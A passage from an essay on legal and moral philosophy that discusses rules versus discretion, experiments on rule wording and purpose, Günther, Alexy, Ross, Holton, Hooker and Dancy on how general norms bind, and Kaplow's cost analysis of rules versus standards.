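In the example, discretion leads to fewer mistakes than the rule only if the agent raises fewer than 40 false alarms, which means wrongly departing from the rule in fewer than about 4.2% of the 950 ordinary cases. But mistakes may not be equally bad. Turning away an ambulance is worse than letting in a van that should have stayed outside. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed exception as 10, always following the rule does 500 units of harm and discretion does 195, so discretion is better although it leads to twice as many mistakes.

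One policy in between is to depart from the rule only in flagrant cases. Suppose, again for illustration, that an agent who does this catches 20 of the 50 exceptions and raises 10 false alarms.

| Policy | Missed exceptions | False alarms | Total mistakes | Cost if a missed exception counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Depart at discretion | 10 | 95 | 105 | 195 |
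| Depart only in flagrant cases | 30 | 10 | 40 | 310 |

Departing from the rule only in flagrant cases leads to the fewest mistakes. It also does the least harm when a missed exception is between half and 4.25 times as harmful as a false alarm. Above that range, full discretion does the least harm, and below it, following the rule without exceptions does. This gives some support to a high threshold, and to Schauer's idea of a peek, when both kinds of mistake are about equally bad, but a high threshold can be the wrong choice when missed exceptions are much worse.

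How easily people can recognise an exception matters as well as the harm done by missing one. An ambulance has a siren and markings, so a warden who admits ambulances will rarely let in the wrong vehicle. If the exception were for anyone with an urgent need, he would have to judge each driver's story. It therefore often makes sense to tie an exception to something visible, even though this leaves out the man driving his injured daughter in the family car.

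Discretion also becomes more useful as a rule becomes less accurate. If the rule were wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, an agent with the same abilities would miss 40 exceptions and raise 80 false alarms, making 120 mistakes instead of the 200 that would come from always following the rule. An official who should have followed a rule closely when it was new may therefore have good reason to depart from it more often after circumstances change.

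In practice, nobody knows the exact numbers, and the available evidence can mislead. A driver the warden wrongly turns away will probably complain, but one he wrongly lets in will not. Schauer doubts there is a general answer to which officials should have the power to set a rule aside, and thinks it depends on the institution, the country and the period. He also has some sympathy for the view that people worry too much about the mistakes officials make by acting and too little about the harm they allow by not acting.

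### Coordination, predictability and power

Rules can be useful even when they do not make decisions more accurate. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, cite an argument by the legal theorists Alexander and Sherwin that perfectly well-meaning people who were not morally omniscient would still need definite rules. They would disagree about what was right, and a rule would let them know what to expect from one another. Legislators who disagree about aims may also be able to agree on a text.

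A parent in the park can let a toddler run ahead because no vehicles are allowed there. If drivers with good reasons brought in 40 vans at unpredictable times, the parent would have to keep hold of the child's hand. The table lists those 40 departures from the rule as successes but omits their effect on people who were relying on it.

This benefit is smaller when nobody else is affected or finds out. Smart gives the example of a man on a desert island who promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he thinks a hospital could do more good with it. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would not weaken general faith in promises. The gardener who drives into an empty park at dawn could similarly say that he has not upset anyone's expectations.

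Schauer considers a law that prohibits police from conducting electronic surveillance without a court order, except in certain emergencies. An officer might reasonably conclude that surveillance would be best in a case the exceptions do not cover. Schauer would still hesitate to let the officer act on that conclusion, because that would let the police revise the rule that restrains them.

In another example, Schauer supposes that Congress decides senators should be at least thirty-five, not thirty as the Constitution provides, because it thinks this would better ensure that they are mature. He argues that Congress has no authority to make the change, even if it is right about maturity. The issue is who should decide, so a better record of decisions would not by itself give Congress the power.

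Schauer thinks this is a more important function of rules than predictability, whose value he says people often overstate. Rules could still bind some officials less tightly than others. A society might let judges revise rules because legislatures are slow, or because some results would otherwise be intolerable. Schauer denies only that judges' special role requires giving them this power, unless someone can show that they would use it well.

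### How vague standards can guide

The argument so far favours definite rules wherever people judge badly or need to know what others will do. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks vague standards can guide people too. In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, Waldron (2011) discusses the Ohio statute at issue in *State v. Schaeffer* (1917), which was about driving at a reasonable speed. Critics say a word like "reasonable" gives drivers little guidance and leaves them unsure of their legal position.

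Waldron replies that the law can guide people's reasoning in more than one way. A driver who must stay below thirty miles an hour can check the speedometer against the limit, while one who must keep to a reasonable speed has to watch the road for conditions such as fog, wet leaves or children near a school. Under this standard, the driver has to work out what the situation calls for. Waldron thinks this respects people's dignity and their capacity to act for themselves as much as a definite rule does, though in a different way.

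To follow the standard, a driver must know what concern it raises and how to think about it, but can decide what speed is safe after seeing the road and any hazards on it, such as oranges spilled from a lorry. But people also have to predict what officials will think. In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* (2016), Waldron acknowledges that people may find it difficult to apply such a standard the way police and judges later do. He thinks standards work best when there is good reason to expect agreement. Experienced drivers and traffic police probably agree fairly well about speed in fog, but parents with electric toy cars and retired neighbours may agree much less about what disturbs other visitors.

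A standard also allows the bias that worried Smart. A driver who is late for work may sincerely overestimate what speed is reasonable. Waldron's argument establishes that such a driver has guidance, but that guidance may be less reliable than a numerical speed limit.

### Experiments on wording and purpose

Psychologists and legal philosophers have tested whether people use a rule's wording or its purpose to judge whether someone has broken it. Struchiner and colleagues told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who, after a dog had run around and barked, banned dogs to keep animals from bothering his customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight possible violations.

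A quiet dog that looked like a toy in a handbag caused little trouble, but 90% of participants said that bringing it in broke the rule. Participants rated a robot dog as almost as annoying as a badly behaved real one, yet only 27% thought it broke the rule, while 48% thought a guide dog did.

In a further study of 200 volunteers, the researchers used four rules and varied separately whether a case broke a rule's wording and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. One rule prohibited shoes in a house, to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording without defeating the purpose, while a barefoot guest with muddy feet defeats the purpose without breaking the wording. Across the rules, the estimated probability that a participant would call a case a violation was 62% when it went against only the wording and 22% when it went against only the purpose. It was 93% when the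 case went against both and 4% when it went against neither. The pattern was similar among participants with legal training, at 58% for wording alone and 25% for purpose alone.

The rule against vehicles in the park was the one exception. The researchers had used a toy car as a case that fell within the rule's wording and outside its purpose, but most participants apparently did not consider it a vehicle. Hart had treated the toy car as doubtful, so it was perhaps not the best choice for a clear case.

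In these studies, the researchers had also asked directly about the wording and purpose, which may have affected the answers. They therefore gave 24 borderline cases to another 175 volunteers and asked different people about the wording, the person's blameworthiness, and whether the person had broken the rule. Judgments about rule-breaking correlated about equally with judgments about wording (0.55) and blame (0.61). Purpose may have mattered more here only because the wording was unclear.

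The last study, with 364 people, returned to clear cases and varied which questions appeared together. When participants also rated whether the person was blameworthy, they agreed more strongly that the person had broken the rule when the person had violated only its wording (4.58 on a seven-point scale) than when the person had violated only its purpose (3.45). Without the question about blame, the averages were almost the same (3.46 and 3.54), so the preference for wording depended on which questions the researchers asked.

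The researchers suggest two explanations. People's idea of a rule may include both its wording and its purpose, so that being asked separately about blame leads them to focus on the wording. Or their idea may include only the wording, and they may say that a blameless person did not break the rule because they have no other way to excuse that person. The results fit both. The volunteers came through social media, and the researchers had not checked whether the breaches of wording were more serious than the breaches of purpose, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about people in general.

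The results support Schauer's claim that people can treat a generalisation as binding even when it fails to serve its purpose. They do not show that people are right to do so, or that they decide what to do themselves in this way. Someone can think both that a guide dog's owner broke the rule and that the owner should have ignored it.

Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found a widespread tendency across 15 field sites to rely more on a rule's wording than on its purpose, though the strength of this tendency varied considerably. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to disregard their moral views of the act. The whole project, including the cross-cultural survey, had 5,794 participants.

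Hannikainen and colleagues also tested whether the need to coordinate might explain this tendency. Giving pairs of players an incentive to match answers without communicating made them keep more closely to the literal meaning. If you do not know a stranger's moral views, it is sensible to guess that they will follow the wording. A cyclist who does not know what the warden considers reasonable is in a similar position. The game rewarded agreement, however, and a cyclist and a warden could agree on what the sign means while both wishing it said something else.

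## Why a general norm can bind morally before all its applications are known

People can follow a rule without thinking that it morally binds them. A cyclist may obey the park sign only because the warden might fine her. But when we blame someone for breaking a promise, we assume that the norm against breaking promises bound them whether or not anyone would have enforced it. The people who taught us that norm could not foresee every promise we would make, just as a council cannot foresee every vehicle that will arrive at its gate. So it is not obvious how a norm can oblige us in a situation that nobody considered when accepting it.

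### An argument that we never know a norm to be valid

The problem is especially clear in discourse ethics, a theory of morality that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed. Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each person's interests. He calls this principle U, for universalisation. Its appeal is that no group can make a norm valid just because the norm suits that group. But it also invites the following argument:

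1. A norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept the consequences of its general observance.
2. Nobody can foresee all of those consequences.
3. Nobody can therefore know that everyone could accept them.
4. So nobody ever knows that a norm is valid.

One could reply that knowledge does not require certainty. We know that aspirin relieves headaches even though nobody has examined every headache. Similarly, we might know that people could accept the consequences of keeping promises.

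This reply weakens the third step, but it doesn't show that the norms we care about most are valid. It is easy to imagine a promise that would be terrible to keep. If a single unacceptable consequence makes a norm invalid, we already know enough to reject the norm of keeping promises. An adequate answer therefore has to explain both why the bad cases we can foresee do not count against the norm and why we may ignore those we cannot foresee.

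### Günther's weaker test

The German legal philosopher Klaus Günther, in *The Sense of Appropriateness* (1988), argued that most objections to moral and legal principles are really objections to how people apply them. He concluded that philosophers had confused the question of whether a norm is valid with the question of whether it is the appropriate norm for a particular situation.

Someone who confuses them will read U as a strong test, under which a norm is valid only if everyone could accept the results of observing it in every particular situation. Applying this test would require unlimited knowledge and time. People would have to describe every situation in which the norm might apply, with all its features, and check that nobody's interests suffered unacceptably in any of them.

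Günther (2000), in *Uma concepção normativa de coerência para uma teoria discursiva da argumentação jurídica*, the Portuguese translation of a 1989 article, calls a norm that passed this test "perfect". Such a norm would regulate its own application, because the people who accepted it would already have considered every situation anyone could meet. The test assumes that every fact relevant to the norm's application is already known and listed, and Günther thought that we would obviously never have such knowledge. Bresolin (2016), in *Klaus Günther e a nova perspectiva sobre a teoria da argumentação*, adds that people's interests change, so even a complete list of situations would not tell us what everyone affected will want.

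Günther therefore proposed a weaker test, under which a norm is valid if everyone could accept the consequences of its general observance when circumstances stay the same. People who discuss the norm only have to consider the features that are present whenever it applies, as far as they can tell with the time and knowledge they have. A norm that passes holds "all things being equal". Habermas accepted the point in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). Bresolin reports that Habermas wrote there that people justifying a norm cannot consider every combination of circumstances in advance and should work with typical cases they can foresee.

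Günther defends the weaker test not only because nobody can meet the stronger one, but also because he thinks it better describes what we mean by a valid norm. He compares two norms. We regard the first, "Do not break promises", as valid even though we know it will sometimes collide with the norm "Help people in an emergency". We reject the second, "You may break a promise whenever you gain by it". Both norms about promises have foreseeable consequences that harm interests everyone shares, so foreseeable harm alone cannot explain why we treat them differently.

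Günther distinguishes the two norms by what we need to know to find the harm they cause. The second norm harms the person relying on the promise every time someone acts on it, so we can reject it without knowing anything else about the situation. The first norm harms someone only if, for example, a third person happens to need help at the same time. Most promises do not coincide with emergencies, and people who need help also generally want others to keep their promises. When a collision does occur, we have reason to look closely at that situation, but nobody has a reason to reject the first norm.

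This explanation answers the harder version of the puzzle, but it leaves open how often a norm may conflict with others before we doubt it. Suppose a norm required people to report every breach of the law they saw. It might seem acceptable if we considered only the breach and the report, but it would constantly conflict with loyalty, mercy and common sense. Habermas's idea of typical cases accounts for this problem better than Günther's idea of features that never vary, because conflicts that happen most of the time are typical.

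### The promise to Smith

Günther illustrates the other question with a man called X, who promises his friend Smith that he will come to a party. Soon afterwards, X learns that Jones, one of his best friends, has fallen ill and needs his help.

X could say that what he told Smith was a promise and that people should keep their promises. Both claims are true, but Jones could still ask why X considered the promise and not the illness. If X answers that the illness is irrelevant, he must already have compared the promise norm with the norm about helping people. He owes Jones the reasons for that comparison, and he cannot find them by checking that the word "promise" fits the facts.

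Günther calls the discussion in which people give such reasons an application discourse. They take the validity of the norms for granted and ask which one fits. They have to describe the situation fully, find all the valid norms that could apply, and interpret them together so that one is appropriate. X has promised to attend a party and a friend expects him, but another friend, Jones, is ill and nobody else can help. Given these facts, the norm about emergencies fits and X should go to Jones. The promise norm remains valid, although it does not decide what X should do this evening.

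Günther argues that a norm that gives way like this still binds X, because it puts a burden of argument on him. X has to count the promise as a reason, and if he doesn't keep it, he has to give a good reason for setting it aside. Jones's illness is a good reason, but finding a better party would not be. If nobody can give such a reason, the norm settles the matter. Even if X can give one, Smith is entitled to hear why X stayed away.

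Günther thinks we would face each situation with no moral norms to start from if we treated the promise norm as superfluous and looked only for a norm that everyone would accept for exactly that situation. Moral Soriano explains in *La aplicación adecuada del derecho* that every norm would then be invalid except the one that suited the case. Smith would have no claim on X until somebody had worked out what was right that evening, so he could hardly rely on X's promise when making plans.

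Günther describes his proposal as splitting the perfect norm into two steps. We no longer have to consider all the features of all situations at once, only all the features of each situation when it comes up. This task is much smaller, but it is still impossible to complete if Waismann was right that no real thing has a maximum description. Günther can answer that the description needs only the features that some valid norm makes relevant, since he allows that people may arrive at the full description by going through the norms that could apply. The colour of Smith's front door can then be left out because no norm mentions it.

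That answer works well for emergencies, which have been familiar for as long as promises, but less well for new situations. Suppose that in January 2020 Anna promised her grandmother, who lived in a care home, to visit every Sunday. By the end of March, Anna might have been carrying a new virus without feeling ill, and a visit could have killed her grandmother and several other residents. The risk is relevant under an old norm against endangering people, so Günther's method gives a sensible result once Anna knows about the virus. In February she may not have known about it, in which case no discussion of her visits could have included it. Günther's view requires her to consider every relevant feature she can discover, count the promise among her reasons, and then act on the norm that fits. A conclusion she reached reasonably could be wrong within a week.

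Günther asks less of judges, who have to decide with little time and incomplete knowledge. They may rely on established patterns of interpretation, which he calls paradigms, instead of working out afresh how all valid norms fit together.

### Alexy's objection

Robert Alexy, another German legal philosopher, accepts that the two questions differ, but argues that "it does not follow that there exist two essential different kinds of discourse" (quoted in Eriksen, *Democratic or jurist made law?*). He thinks that when people apply norms to a hard case, they produce a new, more specific norm, which they have to justify like any other.

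The Spanish legal scholar Leonor Moral Soriano, in *¿Qué discurso para la moral?*, explains the objection with a scene from Erich Maria Remarque's novel *Arch of Triumph*. Ravic is a doctor who has fled the Nazis and practises illegally in Paris. He sees a builder fall to his death along with a beam, which badly injures a woman in the street. If Ravic treats her, the police may discover who he is and deport him, and the Gestapo may arrest him. One valid norm requires people to help the seriously injured, and another requires them to protect their own safety. In the novel, Ravic helps her at once.

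If someone asked Ravic to justify this, he might say that one must help a seriously injured person even at the risk of one's own safety. On Günther's account, this statement describes the situation by its morally important features and shows why the first norm is appropriate. Alexy replies that the statement is itself a norm, and that it does not follow logically from either of the two norms Ravic started with. Neither "help the injured" nor "protect your safety" specifies which takes priority when they conflict, so putting the first above the second needs a further justification.

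According to Moral Soriano, Günther answers that Ravic applies the original norm, "help the injured". The longer versions were not among the norms in conflict, and Günther considers them superfluous. This seems unconvincing. If another refugee doctor found himself beside an injured woman the next day, we would expect the same answer unless someone could point to a difference. Whatever settled Ravic's case therefore settles others like it, and a reason that covers a whole class of cases is hard to distinguish from a norm. Alexy makes a related objection, that Günther's theory contains nothing that could secure equal treatment.

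Moral Soriano adds that Günther's criterion for choosing between descriptions is empty. Günther asks that the chosen norm cohere with the other applicable norms and with the full description of the situation. But Ravic could instead describe his situation as one in which a person must protect himself even if an injured stranger goes without help, and then the norm about safety would fit just as well. Günther deliberately avoided a more substantive criterion, such as a ranking that puts life above safety, because people would have to justify the ranking. His formal criterion therefore doesn't settle which description to use, and replacing it with a substantive one would turn applying norms into justifying them.

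Alexy and Moral Soriano seem to be right that there are not two separate kinds of reasoning, but Günther's answer to the puzzle does not require two. It depends on the weaker test, which Alexy's specific norm can also pass. To accept "help the seriously injured even at some risk to yourself", people need only consider typical cases of injury and risk. If Ravic had also been hiding a family who would be arrested with him, people would have to reconsider the norm and might add another qualification. Each norm in the series holds all things being equal, and people can stop adding qualifications when nobody has a relevant objection left. "Help the injured" remains valid throughout as the norm against which Ravic would have to justify walking away.

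Alexy's second objection concerns participation. Günther limits the time and knowledge people need to justify a norm, but he still requires that everyone whose interests it may affect be able to take part. But nobody can tell in advance who will be affected. When people discuss whether to keep promises, they do not know that Jones will need help when X is due at a party. If participation is also limited in practice, Alexy argues, real people can only approximate the agreement that is supposed to make a norm valid. Part of the original puzzle therefore remains. People discussing the norm can imagine what someone in Jones's position would say, and they may often be right, but they are relying on their own judgment about Jones rather than his consent.

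In law there is a practical reason to keep justifying norms separate from applying them, even if both involve the same kind of reasoning. Eriksen thinks Alexy may be right that application alone cannot guarantee a correct decision, but he still prefers the position of Günther and Habermas on democratic grounds. If judges may draw on any moral argument they find persuasive, they take over the work of the legislature, and citizens who disagree cannot vote them out. Judges should therefore generally treat norms enacted by a legislature as already justified. This is an argument for dividing labour between institutions, but X has no legislature to rely on and must both justify and apply his norms before the party starts.

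### Whether we can understand a norm before applying it

The objection from meaning is more fundamental than Alexy's. To accept the norm "keep your promises", people have to know what it means, and they seem to learn this from cases. If each new case can change what they take the norm to mean, they cannot decide that it is valid before applying it, because they do not yet know what they would be accepting.

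This objection is common among followers of the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that understanding a text always includes applying it to one's own situation. The Brazilian legal scholar Lenio Streck, in *A crítica hermenêutica e a cisão*, criticises Günther from this tradition. He notes that on Günther's own account the separation would be unnecessary if there were an ideal norm for each case, since the application discourse exists to make up for the missing norms.

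Hart's toy car supports the objection, because the council did not have to decide what it wanted until the child arrived. Someone who had accepted the park rule a week earlier could not have accepted that decision too. Promises raise similar questions. We can say that the norm about promises covers the castaway's promise about the jockey club in Smart's example, but that other reasons may outweigh it, or we can say that the norm never covered promises to people who have since died. Before anyone raised the question, there may have been no fact about which of the two interpretations people had accepted.

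Günther can concede much of this. His test already requires people to imagine situations in which the norm applies, since they could not otherwise tell whose interests it affects. But he denies that they must imagine all of them. A child learns what a promise is from perhaps a few dozen examples. She can understand that she should return her sister's bicycle by six, as she promised, without first encountering an example involving a dying man and a jockey club. The objection would succeed if every new case could overturn the meaning of the norm in the old ones, but the toy car did not change what the norm means for the family car.

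So the two stages overlap in time, because people move back and forth between the norm and the cases, but they can still ask different questions as they do. They need different evidence to answer "Is it wrong to break promises for profit?" than to answer "Does this promise outweigh Jones's illness?", even if their answer to the second sometimes changes how they would phrase the first. The objection does show that people who accept a norm commit themselves firmly only about cases like those they had in mind. In a very strange case, their earlier agreement may give them little more than a starting point.

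### Ross's prima facie duties

Other philosophers have avoided the puzzle by rejecting its first premise. In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) did not make moral norms depend on anyone's acceptance of their consequences. He thought we have several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making up for wrongs we have done, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. An act that keeps a promise would be our actual duty if nothing else about it mattered morally, but the same act may also break another duty, such as the duty to help.

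Ross also gave the example of promising to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. He would feel justified in missing the meeting to prevent a serious accident or help the victims of one, but he thought the promise would still matter. We would feel some compunction about breaking it, and would owe it to the friend to make up for it somehow.

A claim about prima facie duty therefore concerns only what a promise contributes to a case, not how the case will turn out, so Ross can make it without foreseeing the case's other features. Similarly, we can know that a weight pulls down one pan of a scale without knowing what somebody will put in the other. Anna's promise still counts in favour of visiting in March, but the danger to her grandmother counts more heavily against it. Both duties bind her, but only the duty not to harm is her actual duty. She should telephone on Sunday because the promise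 still binds her.

However, Ross gives Anna no method for comparing the two. He thought mature people could see that the general duties are self-evident, but that judgments about what to do in a particular case are never certain. He quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. Günther, by contrast, at least tells X to answer Jones's questions. Ross's account also depends on our being right about what is self-evident, while discourse ethics was an attempt to replace such claims with agreement among the people a norm affects.

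Günther also uses the phrase "prima facie", but in a slightly different sense from Ross, who uses it for the moral force that a promise actually has in a case. Günther means the status of an argument before people have considered the whole situation. Once they have concluded that the norm about emergencies fits, his theory explains less about why Smith deserves an apology, although the burden of argument supplies part of the reason.

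### Holton's "that's it" clause

Richard Holton (2002), in *Principles and Particularisms*, suggested that moral principles contain an unspoken condition, which he expressed as "that's it". Roughly, the condition holds when no further fact about the case, combined with some true principle, would change the verdict. X's reasoning before he hears about Jones would go like this:

1. If someone has promised to go to a party, and that's it, then they ought to go.
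2. X has promised to go to a party.
3. That's it.
4. So X ought to go.

The argument is valid in ordinary logic. When X learns that Jones is ill, he can keep the first two premises and give up the third. He then needs another principle, perhaps that if someone has promised to go to a party, a close friend is ill and needs them, and that's it, then they ought to help the friend. If he then learned that Jones's sister, a nurse, had arrived, "that's it" would be false again.

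Premise 3 is a claim of epistemic closure for a single case, and X can easily be wrong about it. Holton differs here from Reiter's default logic, under which the warden in the fog could properly conclude that a vehicle was excluded as long as he knew of no exception. Under Holton's scheme, if Jones is already ill, X has reasoned from a false premise and his conclusion is unsupported, even though he has no way of knowing about the illness and may be blameless.

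Principles with the clause "and that's it" can be false, so they are not as trivial as a requirement to do something except when we shouldn't. An example of a false one is "If an act breaks a promise, and that's it, then the act is right." According to the true principle, a promise is enough to settle the matter when nothing interferes. This is informative because some facts, such as the colour of someone's shoes, are never enough to settle anything.

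Holton agrees with critics of moral principles that perhaps no finite set of principles is sufficient for all of ethics. He denies that this makes each principle false, and he thinks every true moral verdict could still follow from some true principle and the facts. So a principle binds Anna in March, though it may be one that nobody had formulated, such as a principle about promises to visit people you might infect. This is a good account of how a verdict can be principled, but it explains less about how Anna could find the verdict, since to know that "that's it" is true she must already know that nothing else matters.

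### Hooker and the prevention of disaster

Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) keeps the connection between norms and consequences but removes the need to know the consequences. He defends a form of rule-consequentialism in which an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value for people's well-being if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. He gives some priority to the worst off.

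Hooker judges a moral code by its expected value, which depends on what we can reasonably predict, so a rule remains valid even if it turns out badly in a case no one could have predicted. He also counts the effort of teaching the code, which favors a short one. A rule about promises with two hundred exceptions might give better results if everyone followed it perfectly, but few children would learn it.

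A short code will sometimes require something terrible, so Hooker includes a rule requiring people to prevent disaster, even if that means breaking another rule. He does not let them break promises whenever that would do slightly more good, because nobody could then rely on a promise. If X can save Jones's life only by missing the party, the disaster rule requires him to miss it. If Jones has a cold and would like some company, the disaster rule doesn't apply, and X has to ask whether the code's ordinary rule about helping friends is strong enough to excuse his absence.

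Anna's case shows why it matters that Hooker evaluates rules by their general acceptance. Suppose, for illustration, that one visit in a thousand starts an outbreak in the care home. Anna could reason that her visit will almost certainly do no harm, so there is no disaster to prevent. But if a hundred residents each have one visitor a week, the home can expect an outbreak about every ten weeks. A rule that let each visitor ignore a risk of that size would be much worse than one that kept them all away until the danger had passed, so Anna has to stay at home.

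A rule in the best code binds Anna even if breaking it this once would do more good. Smart would call obeying it in that case rule worship. Hooker answers that he doesn't contradict himself by telling people to follow rules that sometimes produce less good, because he doesn't start from a commitment to produce as much good as possible. He argues instead that rule-consequentialism fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals and gives a single explanation for them.

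The word "disaster" remains vague. Some illnesses are worse than a cold but less serious than a heart attack, and whether they justify breaking a promise also depends on how much the promise matters. Hooker accepts that people must use judgment here. A precise threshold would be easier to apply, but it would be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, as precise rules usually are.

### Dancy's challenge

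All of these views assume that making a promise gives you at least some reason to keep it, unless something special has happened. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), that we are not entitled to assume even this. His position, particularism, is that moral thought does not depend on moral principles.

Dancy starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The fact that it looks red is now a reason to believe it is blue. It is no longer any reason to believe it is red, even one that other evidence outweighs.

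He thinks moral reasons behave in the same way. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it. If I then discover that you stole it from the library, he argues, I have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one to return it to the library. Similarly, the pleasure an act would give someone usually counts in its favour, but the pleasure of a crowd at a public execution seems to make the event worse.

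If Dancy is right, an unforeseen circumstance can change more than the final verdict. Ross could say that whatever else turned up in March 2020, Anna's promise would still count in favor of doing what she promised. On Dancy's view, a new circumstance may cancel that reason or reverse it, and nobody can tell from the old cases whether it will. Günther's burden of argument is open to the same objection as Ross's view, since it requires Anna to treat the promise as a reason until she has shown otherwise.

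Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, often reply that Dancy has described the reason too crudely. They say my reason to return the book is that I borrowed it from someone entitled to have it back. On that description, the reason was never present in the case of the stolen book, so it did not change direction. Dancy can respond that the description will need more conditions, because the owner may want the book to burn it, and that the list may never end. He also separates a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. If I promise to do something, my promise is my reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced me to promise isn't a further reason, but without it my promise might give me no reason.

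In *Principled Ethics*, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge (2006) give a different reply, which seems stronger. They argue that reasons can change with context and still follow principles. A principle could hold that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone else's suffering. Pleasure then counts in favour of a picnic but not of an execution, as Dancy describes, and one principle covers both cases. His examples therefore show at most that some principles need conditions, not that there are no principles. He needs a separate argument that nobody could ever finish stating those conditions. Holton's clause gives a generalist one way to accept even that, because a principle that ends with "that's it" does not have to list what might interfere.

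According to Dancy, only the reasons in Anna's actual situation bind her. No norm has to extend from January to March, so there is no puzzle about how it could. He allows that some features are reasons by default, which count unless something prevents them, and promises are a plausible example. But this brings him closer to his opponents than his examples suggest, because Anna may then presume that her promise counts until she finds something that prevents it from counting.

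It is debatable whether Anna's promise stopped giving her a reason to visit. Ross would say that the danger outweighed the promise. Dancy could say that the promise no longer gave her any reason to visit, because its point was to do her grandmother good. One test is whether Anna owed her grandmother anything for staying away. Most people would think she owed at least a telephone call and a visit when it was safe, which suggests that the promise kept some of its force. In the stolen book case, by contrast, I owe the thief nothing for not returning the book.

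Hooker has also objected that people would find it hard to rely on each other if they knew everyone decided each case without principles. Dancy replies that someone who responds well to reasons can be perfectly reliable. That may be true of Anna, whose grandmother has known her all her life. But it is less reassuring about a stranger, because we usually have to accept his promise before we know anything about how he judges reasons.

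## How detailed to make a rule, and whether prediction could complete it

A council that accepts it cannot foresee everything still has to decide how much to settle in advance. "No vehicles in the park" settles more than "Do not unreasonably endanger or disturb other visitors", which leaves wardens and courts to decide most of what is allowed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated this choice as a question about costs. Some legal scholars now think that computers will make the choice unnecessary.

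### What it costs to write and apply a law

For Kaplow, the main difference between rules and standards is that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule typically takes more effort to create, because the council has to find out which features matter and decide what to do about them. A standard tends to take more effort to use, because every visitor has to work out what "unreasonably" means before setting off, and a court may have to work it out again later.

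Suppose, for illustration, that the rule costs 100,000 to write and 10 each time someone applies it, while the standard costs 20,000 to write and 100 each time. After n applications, the total costs are:

Rule: 100,000 + 10n

Standard: 20,000 + 100n

The rule costs 80,000 more to write than the standard but saves 90 per application, so it becomes cheaper after about 889 applications. If people apply the law 500 times before the council replaces it, the rule costs 105,000 and the standard 70,000. If they apply it 10,000 times, the rule costs 200,000 and the standard 1,020,000. This may be why traffic codes contain so many numbers, while the law on rarer events often uses words like "reasonable".

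Precedent strengthens the case for standards. Once courts have decided enough cases, they have in effect written much of a rule, and people can rely on the decisions instead of reasoning from scratch. If the cost of applying the standard fell from 100 to 30 after the first hundred cases, the rule would become cheaper overall only after 3,650 applications.

The council pays for the drafting, while visitors and courts pay for most of the applications. At 10,000 applications, choosing the standard would save the council 80,000 and cost other people 900,000.

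Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Suppose a precise rule about drones is right in 90% of cases, and every operator knows and follows it. A court applying a standard would be right in 98% of cases, but only 70% of operators can predict its decision and act on it, and the others act rightly half the time. About 84% of flights would then be conducted rightly under the standard, compared with 90% under the rule, even though the court is right more often than the rule.

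### Mistakes in unforeseen cases

The cost calculation leaves out the harm a law does when it gives the wrong result. Suppose the rule is wrong in an additional 2% of cases compared with the standard. If each mistake does 1,000 worth of harm, the mistakes add 20 to the average cost of applying the rule, and the rule becomes cheaper overall after 1,143 applications instead of 889. If each mistake does 5,000 worth of harm, they add 100. The rule then costs an average of 110 to apply, compared with 100 for the standard, so it never becomes cheaper, and its disadvantage grows with each application.

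The council will find it hard to estimate that 2%. It can test its draft against every case it has thought of, but those are the cases in which the draft is most likely to work. It could instead look at how often similar rules have needed exceptions. From that it could estimate roughly how often surprises will occur, but not what they will be or how much harm they will do.

A more detailed rule would avoid some of these mistakes. Kaplow separates detail from timing, because both rules and standards can be simple or complex. The council could replace its short sign with forty pages on engine sizes, weights and delivery hours. A warden applying a standard could consider forty features of a case or only the noise. Complaints that rules are over- or under-inclusive are therefore often complaints about simple rules. But the council has to pay for the research behind each extra condition, and drivers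 have to read the forty pages.

### Who decides what the text leaves open

However detailed the council makes the rule, some cases will remain for someone else to decide. Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. Oliver Hart (not the legal philosopher) and John Moore developed a theory of it in "Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" (1990), building on earlier work by Hart and Sanford Grossman. They assumed that the parties to a contract cannot specify what each should do in every event. On this theory, ownership matters because the owner of an asset can decide how people use it in cases the contract doesn't cover.

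Suppose a café owner rents a hut in the park from the council. She could buy equipment for 60,000 that would bring in 100,000, but only if she used the hut in a way the lease does not mention. The council could refuse permission until she agreed to share the income. If they split it equally, she would get 50,000, which is less than the equipment cost. She expects this, so she does not buy the equipment, although it would have brought in 40,000 more than it cost. If she owned the hut, she would buy the equipment.

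The parties only need to expect that some new use will come up, and to consider how the person without control will behave in the meantime. They do not need to know that it will be a hatch for drone deliveries. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that people who can foresee how much they might gain, even if they cannot foresee how, can often write a contract that works as well as a complete one. Hart and Moore replied that this may fail if the parties cannot commit themselves not to renegotiate. The objection is weaker for legislation, because a council that has not decided how much quiet it would give up for toy cars cannot foresee even how much it stands to gain.

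"Incomplete Law" (2003), by the legal scholar Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu, asks who should have the power to make and enforce law for harmful acts that legislators have not described. Courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm and sued, while a regulator can inspect, issue a new rule and stop an activity before anyone gets hurt.

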